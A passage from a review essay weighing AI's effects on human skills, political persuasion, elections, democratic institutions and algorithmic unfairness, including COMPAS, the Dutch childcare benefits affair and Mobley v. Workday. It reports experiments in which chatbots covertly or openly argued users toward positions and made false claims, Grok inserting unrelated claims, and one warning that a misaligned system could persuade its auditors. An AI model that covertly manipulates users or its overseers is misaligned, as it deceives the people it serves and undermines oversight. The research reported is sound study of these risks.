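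AI can strengthen or weaken the fading and the support. Its influence is small while AI is much less capable than people and reaches half its full strength when AI is equally capable. The fading of knowledge corresponds roughly to deskilling, and reasoning contributing less to knowledge corresponds to failure to learn.

Suppose AI makes reasoning fade faster but also helps people turn reasoning into knowledge, as a good tutor might. Let n be the largest proportional increase in fading and p the largest proportional increase in that help. If p is less than n, both abilities decline. If p is between n and about 1.9n, knowledge rises but reasoning still falls. Above 1.9n, both rise, because the extra knowledge supports reasoning enough to make up for the damage. The 1.9 comes from multiplying the two fading rates in the equations and dividing by the product of the two support rates. With n at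 0.5, the model gives these results:

| Help with learning (p) | Change in reasoning | Change in knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −5.8 | −4.1 |
| 0.70 | −2.1 | +3.4 |
| 1.20 | +2.3 | +12.2 |

The model also has a tipping point. If AI weakens reasoning's contribution to knowledge severely enough, people's abilities first decline to a lower stable level. As AI improves further, that level disappears and the decline continues. This happens only if AI at full strength reduces the contribution by at least 1.23 times its original size, so that reasoning ends up reducing knowledge. That is a much stronger assumption than that students skip their homework. With other settings, abilities rise and fall in a cycle of about 31 years, but reasoning then never gets above 43 on the IQ-like scale, which describes no real population.

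Jolakoski and colleagues tried out different values for AI's effects rather than estimating them from data. Their model also represents everyone as one average person, so it cannot show whether damage to beginners would matter more than damage to experts. It starts AI at about 54 percent of human ability, which looks too low for the AI models of late 2026.

The model is most useful for identifying what researchers should measure, especially whether AI raises the knowledge people gain per unit of effort by more than it lowers their effort. It can't be used to estimate how long a loss of ability would last, because Jolakoski and colleagues chose parameter values that make people take at least about two decades to recover most of the way from a disturbance.

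## Evidence on elections, persuasion and civic judgment

The democratic half of the capacity-first view contains three claims that researchers can test separately: AI changes what people believe and how they vote, it spoils the information citizens share so that they can no longer agree on what happened, and it makes people who rely on it less able or less willing to question those in power. A voter could, for example, resist every argument a chatbot makes and still give up on finding out whether a video of her senator is real. Experimenters have studied persuasion intensively, but the evidence on shared information consists mostly of counts and case reports. Capacity-first writers offer the least support for the third claim, although their argument depends on it most.

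### Chatbots that argue for a side

Two large studies of political persuasion appeared on the same day in December 2025, one in Science and one in Nature. In the Science paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Most then chatted with one of 19 AI models instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average.

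In the Nature study, Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots that campaigned for candidates in three national elections. The table combines the two studies, and its election results come from Waldron (2026), *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, a Cornell University account.

| Country | Participants | Subject | Average shift towards the chatbot's side, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
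| UK | 76,977 | Policy issues | 9.4 overall, 15.2 among people who disagreed at first |
| United States | About 2,300 | Harris against Trump, 2024 | 3.9 among likely Trump voters, 1.5 among likely Harris voters |
| Canada | 1,530 | Federal election, 2025 | About 10 among opponents |
| Poland | 2,118 | Presidential election, 2025 | About 10 among opponents |

Americans' views shifted least, probably because most had made up their minds about Donald Trump years earlier. The largest shift in the Nature study was among about 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*.

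Although the conversations shifted views by a few points, Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that they seldom altered how people planned to vote. They made people warmer towards the other candidate without making them cooler towards their own. But ordinary campaigning also has little effect. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

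Much of the effect wore off within a month, but about a third of the American shift remained. In Britain, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained after the same period. A voter who moved ten points after a nine-minute conversation would, on average, still be three or four points from where she started a month later.

The chatbots persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. In the British study, models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. Extra training for persuasion raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, as much as one version of GPT-4o.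 Safeguards at the largest companies therefore cannot stop a determined campaign from getting this ability.

The same methods made the models less accurate. When GPT-4o concentrated on facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent when it used other strategies. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model using the most persuasive combination of methods would shift opinion by 15.9 points and make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7 percent, or about 6.6, would be inaccurate. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16 percent, or about 0.9, were inaccurate.

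The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of this style of argument, not the reason it works. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior researcher on both studies, thinks a chatbot pushed to supply more and more facts runs out of true ones. In all three elections, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more false claims than those supporting left-leaning ones. Even if fact-checkers removed the false claims, a one-sided selection of true ones might persuade nearly as well.

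Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to prepare and could win prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. Coaching with the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve the debaters' results.

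The AI's advantage came from volume. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The result still matters, because nobody outside an experiment will slow a chatbot down to make the contest fair. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that a misaligned system could use the same ability on its auditors, a danger that belongs to the misalignment-first view.

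### From paid conversations to ordinary use

Participants in these experiments had agreed to spend several minutes on a conversation that the researchers had arranged. In the Nature study they also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025) points out. A campaign has to find voters willing to chat and then keep their attention, and a rival may reach them the next day.

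Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens without these advantages. They built a chatbot service with web search and voice, similar to commercial ones, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After people had used it for four weeks to get accustomed to it, they randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for another eight weeks.

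In one group, the chatbot secretly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did so only when the conversation offered a natural opening, such as a question about jobs. The other groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them ended with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued about basic income.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. In a hypothetical ballot on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert arguments would shift the vote by about 1 percentage point, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation would shift it by about 21.

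Part of the explanation is that the covert arguments reached few people. After five weeks only a third of the group had seen basic income mentioned. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page, and the share rose to 60 percent. Assignment to the covert chatbot raised the share of people who met its arguments at least once by 51 percentage points, which allows a rough estimate of the effect on those it reached:

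effect on people reached = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so low reach cannot fully explain the gap. A passing remark is also a weak argument, and a typical covert conversation contained only 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings saw more than twice as many arguments as those who gave it few, but they were no more persuaded.

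The tenfold difference also reflects when the researchers measured opinion. They measured it immediately after the open conversation, but some people had seen the covert arguments weeks earlier. If the open conversation's effect faded as GPT-4o's did in Britain, between 0.13 and 0.15 standard deviations would remain after a month, and the gap would be about fourfold. That is still a large difference, and the experiment is the best available reason to doubt that results from arranged conversations predict the effects of ordinary use.

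Velez and colleagues also suggest that a company would lose customers if its chatbot manipulated them. People with the covert chatbot found it more biased and were less willing to recommend it, but only by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. They trusted and used the chatbot as much as the others did. A company that badly wanted to influence an election might accept that loss.

Clumsy attempts at covert persuasion are easy to notice. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers, so outside auditors could ask the same questions every week and look for changes.

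The experiment lasted eight weeks and covered one issue, and the researchers changed the chatbot's instructions but not its training. A company could steer users on many subjects for years, though that would also give auditors more evidence to find. The effect would probably be even smaller on a more divisive issue.

Users can also raise politics themselves. According to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite, elections or voting came up in about 0.51 percent of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. Requests for advice on how to vote made up about 0.01 percent. At that rate, if Americans held 100 million chatbot conversations a day (a hypothetical figure), about 10,000 would be requests for voting advice. That is too few to decide most elections, but those users are asking for the kind of sustained conversation that persuades people in experiments.

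### AI content in the elections of 2024 and 2026

Before the 2024 elections, officials and technology companies expected a large number of convincing fakes. The best-known American case came in January, when an estimated 25,000 New Hampshire voters received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them to save their vote for November. The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) concludes that the fakes voters encountered that year had limited impact. PolitiFact titled its assessment *Not the AI election*, and R Street Institute's *AI and Elections* calls the effects "far less than originally feared".

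These are judgments by journalists and a think tank. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University took a more systematic approach in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), examining 78 uses of AI in that year's elections collected by the magazine WIRED. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. In Venezuela, for example, journalists used AI presenters to protect themselves from the government. Kapoor and Narayanan also judged that people could have produced the deceptive material cheaply without AI. Their sample contains only cases that somebody noticed, so it cannot show how many good fakes went unnoticed.

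Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier had given a general reason for calm in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023). They argued that false stories were already plentiful and easy to produce, and that demand limits their influence, so a larger supply would add little to it. This is a good argument about fake articles and pictures, which have to compete for attention, but it applies less well to a chatbot that someone has already chosen to consult.

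Campaigns used far more AI in the US midterm elections of November 2026 than in the 2024 elections. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) identified at least 164 political advertisements made or enhanced with AI by 4 September, up from 33 in May. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reported that the project had found 220 by October, worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle.

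Those figures show how quickly campaigns adopted the technology, but the project counts any advertisement made with AI's help, including those that deceive nobody. Some did show voters invented words or scenes. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes one from the Republican party's Senate campaign arm in which James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, seems to say that radicalised white men are the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat. Talarico never filmed it. Another shows Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate, laughing at cards that read "Death to America".

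Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that Republican strategists, after heavy losses at every level, think campaigns are still learning to use AI. Talarico's victory can't establish that the AI-generated advertisements had no effect, because he might have won by more without them, and a bad year for Republicans would have hidden a small benefit. To measure the effect, a campaign would have to show such an advertisement in randomly chosen areas and compare the results with those elsewhere.

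Foreign governments used AI too. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that tried to place almost 100 invented news stories, under the names of seven imaginary reporters, in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Some outlets published them. OpenAI found the operation because the Iranians had used ChatGPT to write the stories, so it would have been harder to catch if they had run an open model on their own computers.

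Ahmed and others at the Brennan Center, a policy institute in New York, also tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently rebutted false claims about elections, such as stories of rigged voting machines. But most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves. A chatbot will therefore probably give voters a good answer about whether a conspiracy theory is true, but may not if they ask whether a video is real.

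Voters now encounter AI when they look for election information. Xinhua cites a survey by a political consultants' foundation in which one in five voters planned to use AI to research a contest on their ballot, and about two in five had already received election details from an AI search summary. Only 1 percent considered AI their most credible source.

Fake videos can also make people doubt real ones, and counting changed votes would miss this damage. After seeing several fake videos of politicians, a citizen may stop believing a genuine recording of a politician taking a bribe. She votes as she always did, but exposing corruption no longer has much effect on her. Researchers could detect this by showing similar groups of people the same mixture of real and fake recordings every year. If people accepted fewer of the real ones over time, the public would be losing a shared source of information,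 even if no fake had ever decided an election.

### Harms that no single answer causes

A developer who checks AI answers one at a time could miss such damage. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), a draft position paper from researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere, gives the example of a citizen who uses AI to write thousands of comments on a proposed regulation. Each comment is polite and relevant, and no safety filter should block it. But the agency has limited staff to read them, so it must either make commenting harder for everyone or stop reading comments closely.

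*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, treats government as a loop. Citizens send in votes, comments and appeals, institutions turn these into decisions, and the public uses the explanations it gets back to decide what to demand next. The revised draft of March 2026 names seven ways AI can damage this loop. The last column of the table gives the paper's view of what better-aligned models could do.

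| Risk | How it arises | Could changes to models help? |
|---|---|---|
| Belief homogenization | Many people take their ideas from a few similar models | Partly, since current training helps cause it |
| Belief reinforcement | Chatbots that aim to please harden their users' views | Partly, for the same reason |
| Congested bureaucracy | AI-written submissions exceed what officials can read | Not by themselves |
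| Epistemic flood | Plausible content costs less to make than to check | Not by themselves |
| Unauditable authority | Officials use AI in more decisions than anyone can inspect | Yes, to some extent |
| Normative centralization | Governments that buy AI also import its developer's values | Partly, since developers build those values in |
| Power concentration | AI replaces the work and participation that gave citizens leverage | Not by themselves |

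The February draft went further, claiming that these risks would persist "even if the alignment problem is solved" and presenting them as problems that changes to models could not fix. The revision is more convincing. If training a chatbot to please its users makes them more stubborn, the company can train it differently, but no comparable fix would protect an agency from a million well-written letters.

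The revision also added well-known co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues say their concerns complement work on catastrophe and argue that societies cannot govern dangerous AI without working institutions. Like the similar argument about citizens' thinking, this argument matters partly because of the risk of catastrophe.

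Several of the studies the paper cites do not fully support its claims. The February draft cites Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), a study of 900 people, as evidence that AI can entrench beliefs. According to the draft, giving GPT-4 personal information about its opponents raised the odds of agreement by over 80 percent compared with non-personalised arguments. But the study's 81 percent figure compares personalised GPT-4 with human debaters, so it does not isolate the effect of the personal information.

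In better tests, tailoring adds little. In the British experiments, it added 0.43 points out of 100. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that tailored messages on controversial American issues were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. A chatbot might still entrench its user's beliefs by agreeing with her for years, but that is a different mechanism from using personal data to persuade her.

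The draft also states that working with AI reduces critical thinking, citing Lee and colleagues (2025), the survey of 319 workers mentioned earlier. That survey relied on self-reports and cannot show cause and effect. The draft's most concrete case of an overwhelmed office involved no AI. After the 2020 election, activists sent so many public records requests that Maricopa County, Arizona, had to divert election staff to answer them. This case shows that officials have limited time, which makes the prediction about AI plausible but does not confirm it.

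The argument about homogenization has a firmer theoretical basis in a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If 101 people vote on a factual question, and each independently has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time, because individual mistakes tend to cancel out.

If 20 of the voters adopt the answer of one chatbot that is right 90 percent of the time, the majority is right about 93 percent of the time. If 40 do, the majority is right about 90 percent of the time, because when the chatbot is wrong, the other 61 can hardly ever outvote the 40 who follow it. The group is then less accurate than it was without the chatbot, even though each of the 40 has become a much better judge.

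This qualifies the reassuring result from the experiments on surrender, in which even a mediocre chatbot raised people's average accuracy, because advice that makes each person more accurate can still make a jury or an electorate less accurate. The loss disappears if the chatbot is accurate enough, and one that was right 99 percent of the time would make this group slightly more accurate than before. Real voters also share newspapers and friends, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues acknowledge, so their mistakes were never independent and the true starting accuracy is lower than 98 percent. On questions of value, such as how much to spend on pensions, there may be no right answer for the theorem to apply to.

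### Relying on AI and challenging officials

The Stimson Center's argument depends on the claim that weaker thinking weakens democracy, which capacity-first writers assert without testing. To test it, researchers would have to find out whether people who come to rely on AI end up knowing less about politics, taking less part in it or leaving more bad decisions unchallenged.

In the Nature study, people who knew less about politics were easier to persuade. In the contest with human experts, AI's advantage was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. If long reliance on AI left people less informed about politics, they would probably be easier to manipulate. But these experiments measured what people knew at the time, so they cannot show whether AI use had affected that knowledge.

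Even if the link is real, it may be weak. The reading trial by Liu and colleagues found an immediate loss of 0.42 standard deviations. Suppose that loss were permanent, and that a one standard deviation improvement in reading raised people's readiness to challenge an official by 0.2 standard deviations. The loss would then lower their readiness by about 0.08 standard deviations. If 10 in 100 families currently appeal when an office wrongly refuses them a benefit, 8 or 9 would do so afterwards. The figure of 0.2 is invented, so the result deserves little trust, but the calculation shows how a substantial effect on a reading test can lead to a modest effect on conduct, which would still involve many families across a whole country.

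A chatbot that explains the refusal and drafts the appeal could easily outweigh that loss. Two of the worries about democracy lead to opposite predictions. If AI makes citizens passive, offices should receive fewer appeals. If AI makes writing nearly effortless, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect, offices should receive too many. Appeal records could help decide between them, but counting appeals would not be enough, because people might send more appeals while understanding them less. Researchers could also take a random sample of official decisions, have lawyers identify the wrong ones and measure what share of those people challenged.

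Other measures of participation have a similar problem. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 19.7 percentage points. The conversations' effects on what people did were not correlated with their effects on what people believed. A count of signatures would show a more active public, but some people may have signed because the AI was good at getting them to sign, which is not what the Stimson Center means by holding power to account.

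Studies of individuals would also miss how a decline in citizens' judgment affects officials. A minister who expects a thousand informed complaints may behave well without receiving any. If she noticed the decline before researchers did, her decisions could get worse while the number of complaints stayed the same. Because this effect is hard to measure, the democratic claim is harder to refute than the claim about school marks, but also harder to use as grounds for putting one harm first.

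### Conversations that corrected beliefs or found agreement

AI's ability to persuade can also help people give up false beliefs. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. A chatbot then answered that evidence point by point. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the drop was still present two months later.

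Later trials support this. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced conspiracy beliefs by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. Waldron describes another study in which the method worked even when people thought they were talking to a human expert. That counts against the suspicion that believers simply deferred to a machine. Cognitive surrender would be a poor way to reduce conspiracy beliefs, since another confident chatbot could restore them.

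Whoever instructs the chatbot decides which way it argues. Hackenburg and colleagues, in their comparison with human experts, also cite research in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. These trials also relied on arranged conversations, so anyone who dismisses the experiments on political manipulation because few people would sit through such a chat has to discount their encouraging results as well. If the effect of 0.45 shrank as much in ordinary use as the effect on basic income did, only about 0.04 would remain. It may shrink less, however, because a believer might raise her theory without prompting. The Brennan Center's tests suggest that popular chatbots would then dispute it, at least if it concerned elections.

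AI can also help people who disagree to write something they can all accept. *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tested this with 5,734 people. Small groups in Britain discussed divisive political questions. Each member wrote an opinion, the AI drafted a group statement, and the AI revised it after members criticised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and their views moved closer together. A virtual citizens' assembly chosen to represent the British population produced similar results.

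Fifty-six percent is only modestly above the 50 percent that would mean no difference, but even matching a human mediator would be useful, since few towns can afford one for every dispute. The participants also had to state their own reasons and criticize a draft, which is the kind of practice that capacity-first writers fear people will lose. Agreeing on a paragraph is much easier than agreeing on a budget, though, and members of a real assembly would have to live with the result. They would also have good reason to ask who had trained the mediator.

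## Court cases, audits and inquiries into unfair systems

Studies of schooling and persuasion compare averages, so they can rarely identify individuals whom AI has harmed. But journalists, courts and official inquiries have named people whom a system treated unfairly, established what officials or companies did to them, and in some cases forced a payment. Such detail is good evidence that a harm happened, though a named victim does little to show that the harm should take priority over others.

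This evidence is much weaker on how common the harm is. Suppose 100 public agencies use software to pick out suspected fraudsters, and journalists investigate three and find that two are unfair. The share among all 100 could be far lower than two in three, because journalists investigate agencies they have received tips about. The records also miss people who never learn that software scored them and so never complain. A list of scandals doesn't show how many people a system affects or how much each of them loses, and both are needed to estimate expected harm.

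### COMPAS and two standards of fairness

COMPAS is an American program that predicts reoffending. Florida's open-records law let reporters at ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, obtain the scores of everyone assessed in one county over two years. Two of the defendants in *Machine Bias*, ProPublica's 2016 investigation, became well known. COMPAS rated Brisha Borden, a Black teenager, high risk, but she faced no new charges. It rated Vernon Prater, a white man with convictions for armed robbery, low risk, but he later went to prison for eight years for breaking into a warehouse and stealing electronics.

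Two cases could be flukes, so the reporters also compared the scores of 7,214 defendants with their arrests over the next two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts any medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. By that definition, COMPAS wrongly flagged 45 percent of the Black defendants who did not reoffend and 23 percent of the white ones. Among defendants who did reoffend, it gave low scores to 48 percent of those who were white and 28 percent of those who were Black.

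Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, denied that the tool was biased. It argued that a score is fair if it indicates the same risk of reoffending regardless of a defendant's race, and ProPublica's own figures come close to meeting that standard. Among those with a medium or high score, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants reoffended.

No imperfect score can fully meet both standards when one group reoffends more often than the other. The table shows two invented groups of 1,000 people each, with 500 reoffenders in group A and 400 in group B. Both versions of the score flag 60 percent of the reoffenders in each group.

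| | Equal risk, group A | Equal risk, group B | Equal errors, group A | Equal errors, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffend | 300 | 240 | 300 | 240 |
| Flagged, do not reoffend | 200 | 160 | 150 | 180 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 60% | 60% | 67% | 57% |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 40% | 27% | 30% | 30% |

With equal risk, a flag means the same thing in both groups, but people in group A who will not reoffend are more likely to get one. With equal errors, those people face the same chance of a wrongful flag in either group, but a flag is a less reliable warning in group B. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published the general relation in 2017:

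share of non-reoffenders flagged = b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × s

Here b is the share of the group that reoffends, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and s is the share of reoffenders whom the score flags. If two groups have the same v and s but different b, their rates of wrongful flags must differ.

In ProPublica's data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. If the share of flagged defendants who reoffended and the share of reoffenders who were flagged had been the same for Black defendants as for white ones, COMPAS would still have flagged 38 percent of the Black defendants who did not reoffend. By this calculation, the difference in reoffending explains about 15 points of the 21-point gap between the two groups' rates of wrongful flags.

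That does not make the 15 points fair. ProPublica counted new arrests, not new crimes, and if police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the score reproduces that injustice. The reoffending rates are also too high. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that the reporters had kept too many reoffenders in their two-year data, which raised the overall rate from about 36 to 45 percent. The error had little effect on the rates of wrongful flags.

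COMPAS also failed Northpointe's own standard because the same label meant a different risk for men and women. Of those rated high risk, 61.2 percent of the men reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5 percent of the women. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but the county did not use it.

### Secrecy and the right to challenge a score

Northpointe builds its COMPAS scores from 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. ProPublica obtained an outline of the formula, but the company kept its proprietary calculations secret. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* reports an attempt to reconstruct part of the formula from public data. The results contradict some of ProPublica's claims about what the formula contains and suggest that many COMPAS scores may be wrong. Such errors can add years to a prison sentence. Even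 if the formula treated every race alike, defendants who cannot see the calculation would have little chance of finding them.

Eric Loomis took a similar complaint to court in Wisconsin after a judge referred to his COMPAS score in sentencing him to six years in prison. He argued that relying on a secret formula denied him due process. The state's Supreme Court ruled against him in 2016, although it acknowledged that the program was opaque, as the Stimson Center points out. The court allowed judges to consider the score if it did not determine the sentence, and required a written warning about the score's limitations, including its secrecy. Loomis could check his answers to the questions, but even with the warning he could not see how much each one counted.

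The Stimson Center treats COMPAS as a failure of accountability and does not mention race when discussing it. It cites researchers in Berlin who found that the program favours jail over bail for people awaiting trial, because it is designed to prevent reoffending rather than unnecessary detention. How much freedom to trade for safety is a political choice, and the center thinks judges and lawmakers should make it openly instead of leaving it to a company's product.

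Its Florida example is the sheriff's program in Pasco County. Officers repeatedly visited the homes of people on a list of likely offenders and issued disproportionate fines to residents for offences such as overgrown grass. A former officer told the Tampa Bay Times that the policy was to "make their lives miserable until they move or sue". Property crime fell, though not necessarily because of the visits, and violent crime rose. Residents sued, and the Stimson Center reports that a 2024 lawsuit ended the program.

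The center calls this AI, but the list relied largely on arrest histories and the judgment of police analysts, and officers decided what to do with it. The case is good evidence of unaccountable power but weaker evidence about advanced AI. It also does not support the idea that people tolerate such treatment because their thinking has weakened. The Pasco County residents could see what was wrong and went to court, as Loomis did in Wisconsin. Loomis lacked access to the formula, and lessons in critical thinking would not have changed that.

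Some writers therefore count COMPAS as discrimination, and others as lost democratic accountability. *Trustworthy AI and Democracy* (Mentxaka, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) includes unfairness among AI's risks to democracy, and lets a case carry one main label and several secondary ones. This is sensible, but it makes counts of cases a poor basis for ranking harms. Suppose that of ten recorded scandals, four involve only discrimination, two involve only lost accountability, and four involve both. Discrimination leads by eight to two if the mixed cases count as discrimination, but trails by four to six if they count as lost accountability.

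### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax office pays childcare benefit in advance and can later demand it back. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to give applications a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and judged this unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials who examined an application did not learn why it had scored high.

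The worst harm came afterwards, and people caused much of it. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that the office had demanded back a whole year's benefit over small mistakes, leaving some parents owing tens of thousands of euros. The office had also investigated families in groups, for example because they all used a childcare agency that officials suspected of fraud. The inquiry blamed ministers, officials, the parliament that passed the strict law, and the administrative judges who had for years upheld its harsh application. The government resigned in January 2021.

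Some families came under suspicion without the model's help, so not all of the harm can be attributed to AI. A fairer law would have limited the damage from a biased score, because a parent wrongly selected for a check would have had to correct a form instead of repaying a year's benefit. But the model helped determine which parents faced the existing law.

More than 69,000 parents applied for compensation. The agency in charge had assessed their applications by the end of 2025, according to a government letter published by the Dutch parliament. It has recognised well over 30,000 parents as victims, who received at least €30,000 each and €40,400 on average. The true number of victims is uncertain because some of those harmed may never have applied.

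By October 2026 the budget for putting things right was approaching €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. That is about €670 for every resident of the Netherlands. Paying all 69,000 applicants the average amount would have cost €2.8 billion. The rest has to cover costs such as further damages, families' debts, support for children and administration.

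The payments do not measure what families lost, because everyone recognised as a victim gets at least €30,000, including those who lost less. In July 2026 the junior finance minister (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2026) wrote to parliament after a newspaper reported possible overcompensation. Other losses are still emerging. In questions to the government titled *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) noted that a court in The Hague had held the state liable on 25 November for harm to the children of one victim.

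The government hopes to finish paying compensation by the end of 2027. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that it will probably miss that date, and that each year of delay costs about €200 million. Thousands of objections are still unanswered. People may therefore wait most of a decade for a remedy, even after an official inquiry, the fall of a government and years of public attention.

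### Mobley v. Workday

The main American case about AI in hiring has not yet produced a finding of discrimination. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use its hiring software and was rejected every time. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that some rejections arrived within an hour of his applying and outside business hours, which suggests that no person had read those applications.

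One of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares an applicant's skills with a job posting and labels the match strong, good, fair or low. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) also describes Mobley's allegation that Workday's algorithms learn from a company's existing employees and from which candidates it has favoured, so that a firm with few older workers would receive few recommendations of older applicants. Workday says that its tools consider only qualifications and that employers can switch the AI features off.

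In July 2024 the court dismissed the claim that Workday discriminated on purpose, but let Mobley continue on the basis of disparate impact. This means a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it disproportionately disadvantages one group, even if no one intended it. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Lin later refused to dismiss a claim that the software uses signs of disability, such as gaps in employment, to flag applicants.

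More than 15,000 people have joined Mobley's lawsuit against Workday. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to split their claims into individual cases and to reject broader class actions over race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data did not include it. Workday also says the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027, more than four years after Mobley sued.

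The comparison between employers is weaker than it sounds, because most applications fail with or without AI. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) cites plaintiffs' figures of more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and more than 27 million job offers. That is about one offer for every 13 applications.

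Mobley's long run of rejections is also limited evidence. If every application had the same independent chance of success, about one in 2,700 people who sent 100 applications would be rejected every time, or nearly 400 in a million. Real chances vary with qualifications and jobs, so the true figure could be much higher.

To settle the question, researchers would compare selection rates for older and younger applicants with similar qualifications, with the AI features on and off. But *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) reports that the court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because the data belong to the employers. Workday therefore cannot freely look up the rates, and each employer sees only its own applicants.

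### Testing language models on job applications

When records are missing, researchers can invent applicants. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang, Lin and Tai (2025) had five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs. They randomly assigned the candidates' apparent race and sex.

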